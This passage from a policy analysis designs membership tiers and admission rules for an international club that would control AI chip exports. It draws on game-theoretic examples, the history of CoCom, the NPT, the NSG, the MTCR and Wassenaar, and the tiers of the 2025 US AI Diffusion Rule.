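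He also leaves out side payments between members because they can lead to endless bargaining, which is a risk with chip quotas too. Suppose three states can share a surplus of 300, and any two of them can agree on a split. If they begin with 100 each, two can agree to take 110 each and leave the third with 80. The third can then tempt one of those two away with a better offer, and so on. A club that negotiated each member's quota separately from a fixed pool would invite this kind of bargaining, while one published share for each tier leaves much less to bargain over.

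Nordhaus would probably object to any tiers except the exemption he allows for very poor countries. He argues that an all-or-nothing penalty is central to his design because it makes each country focus on two possible policies, being in or out, and that proportionate penalties would lead to different outcomes.

### Fitting in a second tier

Tiers become worth considering when states value access differently. Suppose eight of the 20 states value full access at 9 and the other twelve value it at 5. Full duties still have a net cost of 7, so the eight join and gain 2 each. The twelve would lose 2 each by joining, so they stay out. Every state gets a safety benefit of 8 × 3 = 24.

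The club could bring in the twelve by giving every state more. A package 1.4 times as large would be worth 7 to each of them, just enough for them to join, but it would be worth 12.6 to each of the eight, who would have joined for 7. Thompson and Verdier, in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design*, call this the flaw of multilateral agreements, which waste incentives by offering every state the same deal regardless of its compliance costs. Separate agreements with each state avoid the waste, but somebody has to negotiate all of them. According to *Retrospectives*, an article in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*, Buchanan meant clubs to let each person pay an individual price for a shared good. A few tiers would roughly do the same for states.

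A second tier has duties that lower a member's payoff by 3. Each state that takes them on gives every state, including itself, a safety benefit of 1, so joining lowers its own payoff by 2 before counting access. Members of this tier get a share f of full access. The table shows what each kind of state gains compared with staying out.

| Choice | Each of the eight | Each of the twelve |
|---|---|---|
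| Top tier | 9 − 7 = 2 | 5 − 7 = −2 |
| Second tier | 9f − 2 | 5f − 2 |
| Stay out | 0 | 0 |

The twelve join the second tier if 5f − 2 is at least 0, that is, if f is at least 40 per cent. The eight stay in the top tier if 9f − 2 is no more than 2, that is, if f is at most 4/9, or about 44 per cent. Between those limits all 20 states join, and the safety benefit to each rises from 24 to 24 + 12 = 36.

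The range is very narrow. At 42 per cent, the twelve prefer joining to staying out by 0.1, and the eight prefer the top tier to the second by 0.22. The range would vanish if the twelve valued full access at slightly less than 4.5 instead of 5, because they would then need more than 44 per cent to join. It would also vanish if the cost of full duties rose by just over 4 per cent, from 10 to slightly more than 10.4, because the eight would then move down to the second tier at anything above 40 per cent.

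A mistake on the generous side does the most damage:

| Arrangement | Access supplied, in full shares | Safety benefit to each state |
|---|---|---|
| Top tier only | 8 | 24 |
| Second tier at 40 per cent | 12.8 | 36 |
| Second tier at 50 per cent | 10 | 20 |
| Top tier only, with 1.4 times the access | 28 | 60 |

At 50 per cent, the eight move down and every state is in the second tier. Safety falls to 20, which is worse than having no second tier. The last row shows that tiers are a response to scarcity. If the suppliers had plenty of spare chips, they could get far more safety by offering every state a larger package in return for full duties.

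The club can widen the range by offering different benefits in the second tier, not just fewer of the same ones. The second-tier package only has to be worth at least 2 to the twelve and at most 4 to the eight. A fixed share of full access is worth 1.8 times as much to the eight as to the twelve, close to the maximum ratio of 2 that those limits allow. Rented computing and hosted models might be worth 3 to a state without data centres and no more than 3 to a state that has plenty of its own, which would leave a margin of 1 on each side. Duties that depend on a state's role, whatever its tier, also help, because a state cannot escape them by moving down.

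A third tier is harder to add. Suppose that six of the twelve value full access at only 3. They would need two-thirds of full access to accept second-tier duties, but if the second tier offered that much, every top-tier member would move down to it. With the second tier at 44 per cent, states that value access at 5 gain only 0.2 by joining it, so they would move to a third tier that offered them even slightly more. A third tier could therefore offer at most 10 per cent of full access, for duties with a net cost of at most 0.3. In practice, the club could require little more than incident reports from that tier. Each further tier has a narrower range of workable terms, so a designer should start with two and add a third only if its duties are very light.

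Lighter duties alone may not attract more members. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm (2010), in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods*, tested this in a ten-player game. A player acting alone did best to contribute 5, while the group did best if each player contributed 50. Theory predicted that three players would form a coalition if members had to do what was best for the coalition, and six if they had to take only half of their mutual benefits into account. In the experiment, the lighter rule attracted no extra members, but participation rose when each member could propose a minimum contribution and the lowest proposal became binding on all members.

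Players who joined in that experiment got no benefit that outsiders did not also get, so it does not test a second tier whose members receive computing power. But it undermines the idea that a government will join simply because the duties are easy. It also gives a reason to let second-tier states help write their own duties, even though a rule that adopts the lowest proposal may produce weak duties.

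### Starting small or starting broad

The founders also have to decide when to admit the more reluctant states. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1998), in *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism*, study the order and speed with which an institution admits members, and argue that starting small tends to lead to deeper cooperation. Gilligan (2004), in *Is There a Broader-Deeper Trade-off in International Multilateral Agreements?*, illustrates their reasoning with eleven states ranked from most to least willing to cut pollution. Members vote by majority rule on a single limit for all, so the state in the middle decides it. That is the sixth state if all eleven belong, but if only the five most willing belong, it is the third, and the limit is much stricter. In the worked example above, the twelve states that value access less would outvote the other eight in a founding conference of 20.

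Gilligan then shows that admitting a laggard on easier terms can make a treaty deeper when members don't all share a single limit. In his own model, one state proposes a treaty with a separate limit for each member, and the others accept or refuse. Without a treaty, four of his five states would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2. A treaty among the first four brings the world total down to about 3.5. If the treaty includes the fifth state and lets it emit 1.34, the total falls to about 2.2. The fifth state's cut is worth so much to the others that three of them agree to reduce their own pollution from 0.33 to 0.11, while the proposer's rises slightly, from 0.47 to 0.51.

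Gilligan's model relies heavily on the assumption that a treaty needs the consent of every state it invites, so the fifth state cannot refuse and still enjoy the others' efforts. Gilligan acknowledges that without this rule, the fifth state would prefer to stay out. Real treaties seldom require every invited state to sign. A compute club would have to use the loss of access, instead of a unanimity rule, to discourage states from staying out.

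History partly supports both arguments. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer came into force in 1989 with 29 states and the European Community, which together consumed 82 per cent of the world's chlorofluorocarbons. Each had its own permitted level, and Gilligan finds no sign that the founders worried about having too many members. European monetary union needed one money supply for all, and its founders did discuss making some states wait to join. Chacha and Nussipov, in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*, argue that the trade-off appears in a group's first trade agreement, because members of large groups want different things, but not in later agreements. Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, consider the idea of a trade-off too simple because an agreement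 can be deep in one respect and shallow in another.

Their point applies well to compute. Duties that depend on a state's role, such as licensing training runs, can differ between members without much harm. Re-export controls need a common rule, because smugglers will go through the laxest member and every other member will suffer for it. The trade-off therefore returns, and a reluctant founder could weaken the rule. The states that want strict controls should first settle the re-export rule among themselves, then apply it in every tier. The rule should set a minimum, because in the voting model that Gilligan criticises, a common level would let the two most willing states pollute more than they did before.

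This favours a small founding group that writes the common rules and then opens the second tier soon afterwards. A long delay is a problem because each state left outside adds nothing to safety and has more reason to look for another supplier. The club may still grow from a small start, since *A dynamic analysis of international environmental agreements under partial cooperation* finds that a small membership can become large over time if the signatories cooperate only partially. It also finds a choice between agreements that are narrow, deep and long-lived and others that are broad, shallow and short-lived.

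### Where the arithmetic could fail

The worked example treats states as equal in everything except how much they value access, but most of the world's new AI computing power goes to the United States, so its conduct matters far more than that of most other states. Suppose that two of the eight top-tier states each contribute 9 to everyone's safety and the other six contribute 1 each, so that the total is still 24. If one of the two leaves, every state loses 9, while all twelve second-tier members together add only 12. A designer should therefore consider how much risk the members control before considering how many members there are.

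Differences between states do not generally make cooperation easier. Diamantoudi, Sartzetakis and Strantza (2018) analysed a pollution game with two types of country, one more sensitive to the damage than the other. Any stable coalitions were very small, and no larger than those among identical countries. In their model, members received no exclusive benefit, so the result is another argument for reserving benefits for members and only weak evidence against tiers.

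The example also adds up the states' contributions to safety as if they were independent, which is not true for some dangers. If a single careless laboratory could cause a catastrophe, supervising nine of the ten states that have such laboratories would leave much of the danger in place, and the tenth state would be worth more to the club than a dozen small users.

Nobody will know the values 9 and 5 in advance either. Governments have a reason to hide them, because one that pretends to care little about chips may get easier terms. Suppose that the averages are right but the values vary. Four of the eight states value full access at 8 and four at 10, while the twelve divide equally among 4, 5 and 6. With the second tier at 42 per cent, the four states at 8 would gain 1 in the top tier and 1.36 in the second, so they move down. The four at 4 stay out. The safety benefit to each state is then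 24, the same as the designer expected with no second tier. At 37 per cent, all eight states stay in the top tier and only the four at 6 join the second, which gives 28. Each state that moves down from the top tier lowers every state's safety benefit by 2, while each state that joins the second tier from outside adds only 1. The club should therefore open the second tier with a low offer and raise it once it sees who joins, which is also much easier than cutting a high one.

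The most doubtful assumption is that suppliers will turn away customers who refuse the terms. Suppose a sale is worth 2 to a supplier, and the supplier gains another 3 in safety if the customer takes on full duties. Selling without conditions gives the supplier 2. Insisting on full duties gives it 5 if the customer accepts and nothing if the customer goes elsewhere, so insisting is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is at least 2 in 5. Second-tier duties would add only 1 in safety, which raises the required chance to at least 2 in 3. Suppliers will therefore find it harder to insist on light duties than on heavy ones, unless they have committed themselves beforehand.

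This calculation depends on the chip market. While other buyers are waiting, a supplier that refuses one customer can sell the same chips to the next and lose almost nothing, but once supply catches up with demand, each refusal costs it a full sale. If a supplier outside the club fills the refused order, the customer is also less likely to accept the club's conditions. The founders would therefore be wise to write those conditions into their export laws while chips are still scarce.

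Competition among the suppliers adds to the problem. The firm that makes the sale keeps the whole profit, and its government collects the tax, while the loss of safety falls on all 20 states, so each supplier would prefer that the others refuse to sell. The governments that control the chip supply need to commit to the same conditions at the same time, before the club offers a second tier.

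## Choosing classes and admission rules: the record of the supplier regimes

A supplier that agrees to sell only on conditions must decide which states meet them. Governments have faced this problem since CoCom began in 1949. Most of their written admission requirements are sensible, such as having working export controls. But in the surviving regimes every existing member must also consent to a newcomer, and members have reportedly withheld consent over disputes unrelated to the technology.

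### The classes and their terms

CoCom divided countries into three classes. Its members (the NATO countries except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia) kept common lists of strategic goods and needed one another's consent to make exceptions for the more sensitive ones. Proscribed destinations, chiefly the Soviet Union, its allies and China, could buy listed goods only through such exceptions. A middle class of cooperating third countries emerged in the 1980s, including Austria, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland. They had no seat on the committee, but they ran export controls comparable to the members', and the United States licensed sales to them on terms similar to those for members. Neutral governments could accept this arrangement because they did not have to join what was in effect a committee of the Western alliance.

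The cooperating countries are the closest historical match for the second tier of a compute club, since they took on duties in return for better supply and had no vote. States could also move between the classes. In 1992, two years before CoCom closed, its members took Hungary off the proscribed list after Hungary had set up its own controls. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has no intermediate class. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which draws lessons for AI from five security agreements, describes CoCom as the stricter of the two.

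The NPT, in force since 5 March 1970, has two classes of members. The nuclear-weapon states are those that built and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, Russia (as successor to the Soviet Union), Britain, France and China. These five promise not to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone and to negotiate in good faith on disarmament. All other parties give up nuclear weapons and accept international safeguards. In return, the treaty affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy. Article III.2, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Export controls* (2026), contains the safeguards condition on supply that Belfield would copy for chips.

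No state can now enter the upper class. India, which first tested a device in 1974, could join the treaty only by giving up its weapons, and it has never joined. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes continuing divisions among the parties over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses after that year's review conference. A compute club would repeat the mistake of closing its upper class if it reserved its top tier for states that had frontier laboratories when it was founded.

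The table sets these classes beside the members and adherents of the NSG and the MTCR.

| Class | What the state received | What it owed |
|---|---|---|
| CoCom member | Easier trade with other members, and a veto over exceptions | Common control lists |
| CoCom cooperating country | Similar licensing terms from the United States, but no vote | Comparable controls |
| CoCom proscribed destination | Sensitive goods only by exception | No general duties |
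| NPT nuclear-weapon state | Recognised status | No transfer of weapons, and talks on disarmament |
| NPT non-nuclear-weapon state | Peaceful nuclear trade | No weapons, and safeguards |
| NSG or MTCR member | A vote and shared information | The common guidelines |
| NSG or MTCR adherent | No vote | The same guidelines, applied voluntarily |

The status in the last row gives adherents little in return for their commitments, and few states have taken it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group reported in May 2026 that six non-members have declared that they follow its guidelines: Israel, India, Pakistan, Namibia, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. The group does not verify these declarations. The MTCR's website lists only Cyprus, Estonia, Kazakhstan and Latvia as adherents, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* adds four states that adhere less formally.

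If an MTCR member refuses an export and notifies the other members, they must consult it before considering the same sale. Adherents do not have this obligation. A compute club should extend this "no-undercut" rule to every tier, because a buyer refused by one host will try another.

### Written tests and actual practice

The regimes' criteria overlap a good deal:

- NSG members consider whether an applicant can supply listed items or lies on their transit routes, acts in line with the guidelines, and has a legally based export control system. It should also belong to the NPT, one of five regional treaties on nuclear-weapon-free zones or an equivalent agreement, comply fully with it, and support wider efforts against weapons of mass destruction.
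- MTCR members, according to the MTCR's *Membership* page, tend to consider whether an applicant would strengthen non-proliferation, shows a lasting commitment to it, and has export controls that it enforces effectively. Teams from four member states visit the applicant's capital.
- Wassenaar members consider whether an applicant produces or exports arms or industrial equipment, uses the common control lists, follows suitable non-proliferation policies and maintains fully effective export controls. The WTO's *Wassenaar Arrangement*, a chapter that the Wassenaar secretariat wrote for a World Trade Organization guide, describes membership as open to all states that meet the criteria.

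These are factors to weigh, and meeting them all does not entitle a state to enter. The distinction became important when the United States wanted India in the NSG. According to Biswas, writing for the Observer Research Foundation in Delhi, the US government circulated a paper a month before the group's June 2011 meeting, pointing out that the rules require members to consider the factors, including NPT membership. On this reading, members could admit a state that failed one.

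The NSG had been flexible about membership before. France took part from January 1978 but did not join the NPT until August 1992. Argentina and Brazil also entered the NSG before they joined the NPT, though both were already bound by the Treaty of Tlatelolco, a Latin American treaty that the membership criteria accept. The NSG has also applied its supplier test loosely, since Luxembourg, Malta and Iceland are members and none of them has a nuclear power industry.

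The MTCR has been harder to enter than the NSG. All 27 members of the European Union belong to the NSG, but nine are outside the MTCR: Croatia, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Malta, Romania, Slovakia and Slovenia. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) explains that the Union bases its common export control law on the regimes' lists. These nine therefore use the same missile technology list as the eighteen that are members, so the text of their export laws is unlikely to be what keeps them out.

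The order in which states joined probably matters more. Türkiye, which does not recognise the Republic of Cyprus, joined the MTCR in 1997 and was a founding member of Wassenaar. Cyprus belongs to neither. Both joined the NSG on the same day, 20 April 2000. The regimes keep their deliberations confidential, and the dates alone do not prove that Türkiye objected, but they fit what we would expect if the first of two rivals to join could keep the other out.

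The regimes have almost stopped admitting members. The MTCR had 34 members by 2004 and has added only India since. The NSG last admitted a member, Serbia, in April 2013. It still wants other states to follow its guidelines, and it told the NPT review conference about a seminar it had held for African states that already do so or are considering it (Nuclear Suppliers Group, 2026). Those states will probably be adherents rather than members for a long time.

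### Argentina, South Africa and Brazil

All three had worked for years on nuclear or missile technology that alarmed the regimes' existing members, and they ended the most worrying part of that work before they were admitted.

In the 1980s Argentina developed the Condor II, a ballistic missile with a planned range of about 1,000 kilometres, in a project with links to Egypt and Iraq. President Menem's government cancelled it in 1991 and later handed over components to be destroyed. Argentina joined the MTCR in 1993, the NSG on 12 April 1994 and the NPT in February 1995.

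South Africa went further, since it had built six nuclear bombs. It dismantled them, joined the NPT in July 1991, and revealed them publicly only in March 1993. That year it also cancelled a space launcher whose rockets could have served as missiles. It joined the NSG in March 1995 and the MTCR later that year.

Brazil's armed forces had run a secret nuclear programme alongside the civilian one, and President Collor publicly renounced its military aims in 1990. The next year Brazil and Argentina set up a joint agency to inspect each other's nuclear sites, and agreed with the IAEA on safeguards covering all their nuclear material. Brazil joined the MTCR in 1995 and the NSG on 19 April 1996, but did not join the NPT until September 1998. Unlike South Africa, it kept its space launcher programme after joining the MTCR, and it first attempted a launch in November 1997.

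Case-by-case judgement left Brazil and South Africa with different obligations on space launchers in practice, although both joined the MTCR in the same year. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit is hard to tell from a long-range missile, and the MTCR's guidelines place space launchers in the most restricted category. There may have been good reasons to treat the two states differently, since South Africa had built nuclear bombs and Brazil had not, but applicants had no published criterion for predicting the outcome.

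All three remain members of both regimes in 2026, and they have held the NSG chair in turn since 2022, with Argentina followed by Brazil, South Africa, and then Argentina again for 2025–2026. Argentina and South Africa also belong to Wassenaar, though Brazil does not. States that members once refused to supply can go on to chair the group, which is a reason for a compute club to give former offenders a path to higher tiers.

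### India: access first, a vote in some places

India's case separates two things that clubs usually bundle, access to the goods and a say in the rules.

After India's nuclear test in 1974, the main suppliers created the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), and from 1992 its safeguards condition ruled out most new nuclear sales to India. In July 2005 President Bush and Prime Minister Singh agreed to reopen civil nuclear trade. India promised to separate its civilian facilities from its military ones, put the civilian ones under IAEA safeguards, continue its moratorium on tests, tighten its export controls and follow the NSG's guidelines. Fourteen of its 22 built or planned power reactors would come under safeguards. On 6 September 2008, after objections from several smaller states, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, the NSG's members agreed to allow sales to India's safeguarded civilian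 facilities.

The exception came with light supervision. Members report approved transfers to one another and consult regularly, and the chair confers with India. Members can call a meeting if they think it necessary, but the policy has no end date and does not specify what happens if India resumes testing. India had received the main benefit the suppliers could offer, and it could keep any reactor it bought.

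India still had no vote, so it could only protest in 2011 when the members restricted sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology to buyers that belonged to the NPT.

India applied to the MTCR in 2015. Italy withheld its consent that October, and press reports tied the refusal to India's detention of Italian marines accused of killing two fishermen in 2012. The last marine held in India went home in late May 2016. No member then objected before the deadline, and India joined on 27 June. The Indian government's announcement, quoted in Sputnik (2016), thanked every member for its support. India's missiles had not changed between the refusal and the admission. India also kept its long-range missiles, whereas Argentina had given up the Condor. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *MTCR Fact Sheet* (2020) suggests that membership may help legitimise such weapons in other members'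 eyes, and that this may have influenced India's decision to join.

India joined Wassenaar in December 2017 and chaired it in 2023, but it has not been admitted to the NSG. India applied to the NSG in May 2016, and Pakistan applied within days. The group's meeting in Seoul that June ended without agreement, and China was the most prominent opponent. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) at a Glance* attributes the group's division partly to India being outside the NPT. India was still seeking support in 2026, when India Gazette's *Slovakia reaffirms constructive approach* reported on a joint statement by the Indian and Slovak prime ministers.

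Before the 2016 Seoul meeting, the Carnegie Endowment (2016) had argued that the NSG needed a general policy on applicants outside the NPT. It cited the nuclear capabilities of both India and Pakistan, and some members' wish to admit India for reasons unrelated to nuclear trade. A general policy would also have to address the order of entry, since India could veto Pakistan's admission if it joined first. In December 2016, Rafael Grossi, a former NSG chair, circulated a draft that tried to solve this by having each non-NPT entrant promise not to be the only member blocking the next, but the members did not adopt it.

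The 2008 exception is a useful model for a compute club's second tier because it shows that a state will accept inspections in return for access without a vote. The suppliers erred, however, in giving it no expiry date or schedule of consequences. A club could make the same kind of offer for three years at a time, with renewal tied to an audit.

### China's unanswered application

China criticised the supplier regimes for years as exclusive and discriminatory, but NTI notes that China's non-proliferation white paper of December 2003 presents them as models to follow. China had already promised in November 2000 not to help other countries develop missiles that could carry nuclear weapons, and in August 2002 it published its own list of controlled missile exports.

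China joined the NSG on 27 May 2004 and applied to the MTCR the same year. MTCR members did not admit it when they met in Seoul that October. The United States, in particular, doubted that Chinese firms had stopped selling missile technology to countries such as Iran and North Korea. An NTI page dating from no later than April 2026 still describes the MTCR application as under review. SIPRI writes that China's applications to Wassenaar and the Australia Group also stalled.

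The doubts about admitting China to the MTCR were reasonable, because a member's vote is hard to take back. Wasil and colleagues point out that Wassenaar has no formal way to expel a member, and Russia has used its seat there to hold up changes to the control lists. But leaving China's application open for 22 years has wasted whatever influence the prospect of admission gave the members. China has agreed to apply the MTCR's guidelines, so it carries much of the formal burden, but it takes no part in the members' exchange of information and is not bound by the no-undercut rule. It also doesn't know what it would have to do to be admitted. Refusing the application with stated reasons and a date for the next review would have had little downside for the members and would have given reformers in Beijing a basis for their arguments.

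China can veto India's admission to the NSG, and since 2016 India has been able to veto China's admission to the MTCR.

### Whether membership changed behaviour

Argentina, South Africa and Brazil all gave up weapons programmes before they joined the regimes, which makes it hard to establish that the regimes were responsible. Argentina cancelled its missile two years before it entered the MTCR. South Africa had dismantled its bombs about four years before it entered either regime, and Brazil renounced a military nuclear programme five years before it entered. Entry could have caused these decisions only if the governments made them in order to be let in.

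These governments had other strong reasons. Argentina and Brazil had returned to civilian rule and no longer saw each other as a likely enemy, and Argentina badly needed credit and American goodwill. South Africa's government was preparing to give up power, and Cuban troops were leaving Angola. Export controls had also made the missile programmes slower and more expensive. The regimes had this effect by denying supplies to outsiders, and would have had it whether or not anyone offered those outsiders membership.

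A fair test of whether membership changes export policy would compare states that were equally willing to change, some admitted and some not. The nine EU members outside the MTCR roughly fit the second group. They apply the regime's control list through EU law, as the eighteen EU members inside do, so membership would add little to their formal rules. It might still improve enforcement, since members share intelligence about suspicious buyers, but this comparison does not measure that. India's delayed admission also provides limited evidence. Italy kept India out for eight months for an unrelated reason, but India had already undertaken in 2005 to follow the guidelines. If membership changed India's export policy, the change was small compared with what India had conceded to get nuclear trade.

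That concession is better evidence for a compute club than any of the entries. India opened reactors to inspectors under an agreement that led to the 2008 exception, and it would have had little reason to do so otherwise. In some ways India gave up little, since it was already observing a moratorium on tests and kept eight reactors outside safeguards. But the sequence supports a causal effect, because the suppliers withheld nuclear trade for decades and then offered it on terms, and India accepted duties it had long refused.

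Wasil and colleagues list benefit-sharing among the features that agreements use to attract members, citing the IAEA's help with nuclear energy and the chemical weapons organisation's help with peaceful chemistry. Their case studies show that the practice is common but do not compare states that received such help with similar states that did not, so we cannot tell from them how much the help increased compliance. The Nuclear Suppliers Group says that almost all its members' refusals of export licences concerned states with unsafeguarded nuclear programmes. If that is right, the members have mostly applied their main condition as written, but the figure comes from the group itself and does not count sales that exporters never proposed.

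The designer should therefore expect the club to influence states mostly through conditional access, and only a little by giving them a seat. If a club admits only states that already behave well, its members may never break the rules even though the club has not made anyone safer.

### Published criteria or case-by-case judgement

With published criteria, a government knows what it must do to join, and reformers inside it can promise that their changes will lead to admission. Published criteria also protect applicants from being blocked over unrelated disputes. If the MTCR's members had committed to admitting any state that met their criteria, Italy could have blocked India only by finding fault with its export controls.

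The weakness of these rules is that a state can meet the letter of a rule without sharing its purpose. The NSG's members learned this in the early 1990s, when a party to the NPT turned out to have pursued a secret weapons programme. In 1994 they brought back judgement as a second test after the rule, adopting the principle that a supplier should approve a sale only if it is satisfied that the sale will not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, whatever treaties the buyer has signed.

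The club can set different admission rules for each tier. A checklist is enough for the second tier, which would mostly receive rented computing and hosted models, because the club can cut off the service if it admits the wrong state. The checklist should require a law that lets the government license AI developers, a register of large data centres, a ban on resale to barred users, and an office that answers other members' questions. For the top tier, where members receive large numbers of chips and help write the rules, the founders should add a visit by technical experts, modelled on the MTCR's, and a judgement on whether the state enforces its laws. Any member that objects should have to give the applicant a written reason related to safety or security.

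None of the criteria should depend on past events that a state cannot change. Requiring that a state "trained a frontier model before 2027" would close the top tier to new members, as the NPT did with its class of nuclear-weapon states. Any state could meet a criterion such as "licenses every training run above the threshold".

### Duties before benefits, and probation

Argentina and South Africa met every requirement before joining. This order is safest for the suppliers, because they don't have to rely on an applicant's promises. It is much less attractive to an applicant if the benefits might not last, as could happen with chips if a rival supplier caught up.

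Suppose a state loses 2 units a year by carrying out its duties and gains 3 a year from full access. It expects access to be useful for five years, after which it could buy elsewhere. If it must carry out all its duties for two years before it gets any access, it loses 4, then gains a net 1 a year for three years. It would end up 1 worse off, so it stays out. If it gets half the access during those two years, it loses only 1 in that time and ends up 2 better off. If access were useful for ten years, the state would end up 4 better off even with no access in the first two. A long probation without access therefore suits a club with a secure monopoly, which a compute club is unlikely to have.

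Partial access on probation gives a state an incentive to join for two years, take what it can and leave. The club can guard against this by supplying services, not chips, until the probation ends. The state should fulfil the least burdensome and most informative duties, such as passing the law and opening the register, before the first delivery of any kind.

Probation should also have a time limit. Adherence to the NSG's guidelines works as an informal probation, since members count it in an applicant's favour, but it can continue indefinitely. Israel declared its adherence in August 2004 and has still not become a member. A compute club's charter should set the length of probation, perhaps two years, and require the club to then promote the state, refuse to promote it, or extend its probation once for stated reasons.

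### Contracts that already exist

Founders will ask the club to exempt their existing contracts. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) made this exemption in 1992, when they applied their safeguards condition only to new exports. Russia later built reactors for India under a 1988 agreement, and China claimed a similar exemption when it sold reactors to Pakistan.

There is a decent case for such exemptions. A supplier that breaks a contract may have to pay damages, and other buyers will wonder whether their orders are safe. A government whose firms stand to lose large sales may refuse to join at all. But chip contracts can be very large. At the Emirates' 500,000 chips a year, an exemption covering four years of deliveries would allow two million chips to be delivered outside the club's rules, enough for a hundred clusters of 20,000.

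The founders can limit the damage by exempting the sale of the chips but not their use. The supplier would still deliver what it had promised, but the host would have to register the data centre, secure it and screen its tenants from the day the charter took effect. Each founder should list its exempt contracts before signing, with the number of chips and the last delivery date, and nobody should be able to add to the list or extend an entry afterwards. A vague exemption for "existing cooperation" leaves room for argument over whether a new order belongs to an old deal.

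### Promotion by right or by vote

A vote gives existing members confidence that they will not have to share secrets with a state they distrust. Under consensus, though, the chance that some member will veto an applicant over an unrelated dispute grows with the membership. If each member has a 2 per cent chance of doing so, the chance of at least one veto is 15 per cent with eight members and 62 per cent with 48, the present size of the NSG. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime* makes the same complaint about the MTCR and suggests majority or two-thirds votes for some decisions, as well as criteria-based expansion.

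Automatic promotion avoids this but shifts the pressure to whoever certifies that a state has passed. It is also riskier where the club can't easily reverse a mistake. Entry to the second tier could therefore be automatic. Once technical staff certify that an applicant meets the checklist, it would enter on a fixed date unless the members vote to stop it. Entry to the top tier should require a vote with a deadline, so that no application can stay open for two decades.

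If two rivals such as India and Pakistan both qualify for a tier, the first to enter should not vote on the other's admission. The club could admit them on the same day, as the NSG did with Cyprus and Türkiye, but the state that is ready first would have to wait for the other. A better rule would require every member to agree, on joining, not to vote on any applicant with which it has a declared territorial or military dispute. The member could still send evidence about the applicant to the technical staff, who would have to respond in writing.

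## Judging the tiers tried for AI chips since 2025

The supplier regimes negotiated their membership classes. For AI chips, the United States has set most of the tiers alone, and it has changed them several times in two years. In January 2025 it divided the world into three tiers, and in May it announced that it would not enforce them. A draft that graded purchases by size leaked in March 2026, and the government withdrew it. In November 2026 the United States brought five countries under licensing in the same week that one of them, Singapore, signed a declaration of partnership with it.

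These schemes are the only tiers for AI chips that governments have tried, although none of them was a club. Four questions help in judging them: is the criterion public, can a state move up, does status bring a firm benefit, and does the scheme improve safety?

### Three tiers and a national cap

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, took effect on 13 January 2025, a week before President Biden left office. The Bureau, which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, required a licence to send advanced AI chips to any country and then treated destinations in three ways:

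- The top tier held the United States and 18 others. Twelve were in Europe (the United Kingdom, Norway, Sweden, Denmark, Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Belgium, France, Ireland, Spain and Italy), and the rest were Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia and New Zealand. Companies based there could generally buy the best chips without a licence.
- The bottom tier held Macau and the countries under a US arms embargo, including China and Russia. The Bureau would presume against any licence.
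- The middle tier held everyone else, about 120 countries by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. Among them were Poland, India, Israel, Singapore, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates. The Bureau would normally approve licences until a country reached a fixed cap.

A company's status depended on where it and its ultimate parent had their headquarters, so a Chinese firm's subsidiary in Germany did not count as German. Buyers in the top tier also had to certify that they would not pass chips to companies from outside it, or rent those companies enough computing power to train a frontier model that the rule controlled.

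The Bureau gave two criteria for the top tier. The government must have taken measures to prevent diversion, and the country must have an "ecosystem" that encourages firms to use advanced AI to further the security and foreign policy interests the country shares with the United States. A state can meet the first criterion by passing and enforcing a law, but the second depends mostly on whether it is a US ally. The Bureau did not publish how any country performed on either criterion.

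The Bureau expressed its limits in total processing performance (TPP), which multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. An Nvidia H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 15,800. The cap for each middle-tier country was 790 million TPP, equal to about 50,000 H100s or about 22,000 of Nvidia's later, faster B200s, which have a TPP of about 36,000 each.

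| Limit | TPP | H100s, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26,900,000 | 1,700 |
| Top-tier purchases large enough to report | 253,000,000 | 16,000 |
| National cap, 2025–27 | 790,000,000 | 50,000 |
| National cap after government assurances | up to 1,580,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Approved national company, early 2025 | 633,000,000 | 40,000 |
| Approved national company, end of 2025 | 1,582,500,000 | 100,000 |
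| Approved national company, 2027 | 5,064,000,000 | 320,000 |

The cap applied to all the chips installed over the three years and was the same for every country in the tier. Malta could have had about one H100 for every 11 people, and India one for every 28,000.

A government could up to double its cap if it assured the United States that it would protect the chips in line with American security interests. The Bureau would then put the country on a second list. But the rule did not specify what the assurances must contain, and it described no way to apply for the top tier. In effect, a middle-tier country could move up one step, to the higher cap, and American officials would judge each case.

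### The companies' route

Middle-tier countries could get far more computing through approved companies than under the cap. The Bureau offered two kinds of approval to companies that owned the chips in their data centres and passed an intensive security review.

Only companies based in the top tier could get a "universal" approval, which let them build data centres anywhere outside the bottom tier. They had to keep at least 75 per cent of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and could put no more than 7 per cent in any other single country. American companies also had to keep half of theirs in the United States. A company with a million H100s could therefore have put 70,000 of them in India, more than India's national cap.

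A "national" approval was open to companies from any country outside the bottom tier. Each approved company could install chips up to a limit that rose on a published schedule, and these chips did not count against the country's cap. By 2027, one approved company could have held more than six times that cap in a single country, and several such companies could have operated there. The Bureau set the limits so that the companies' clusters would stay about 12 months, or one generation, behind what it expected the most advanced models to need.

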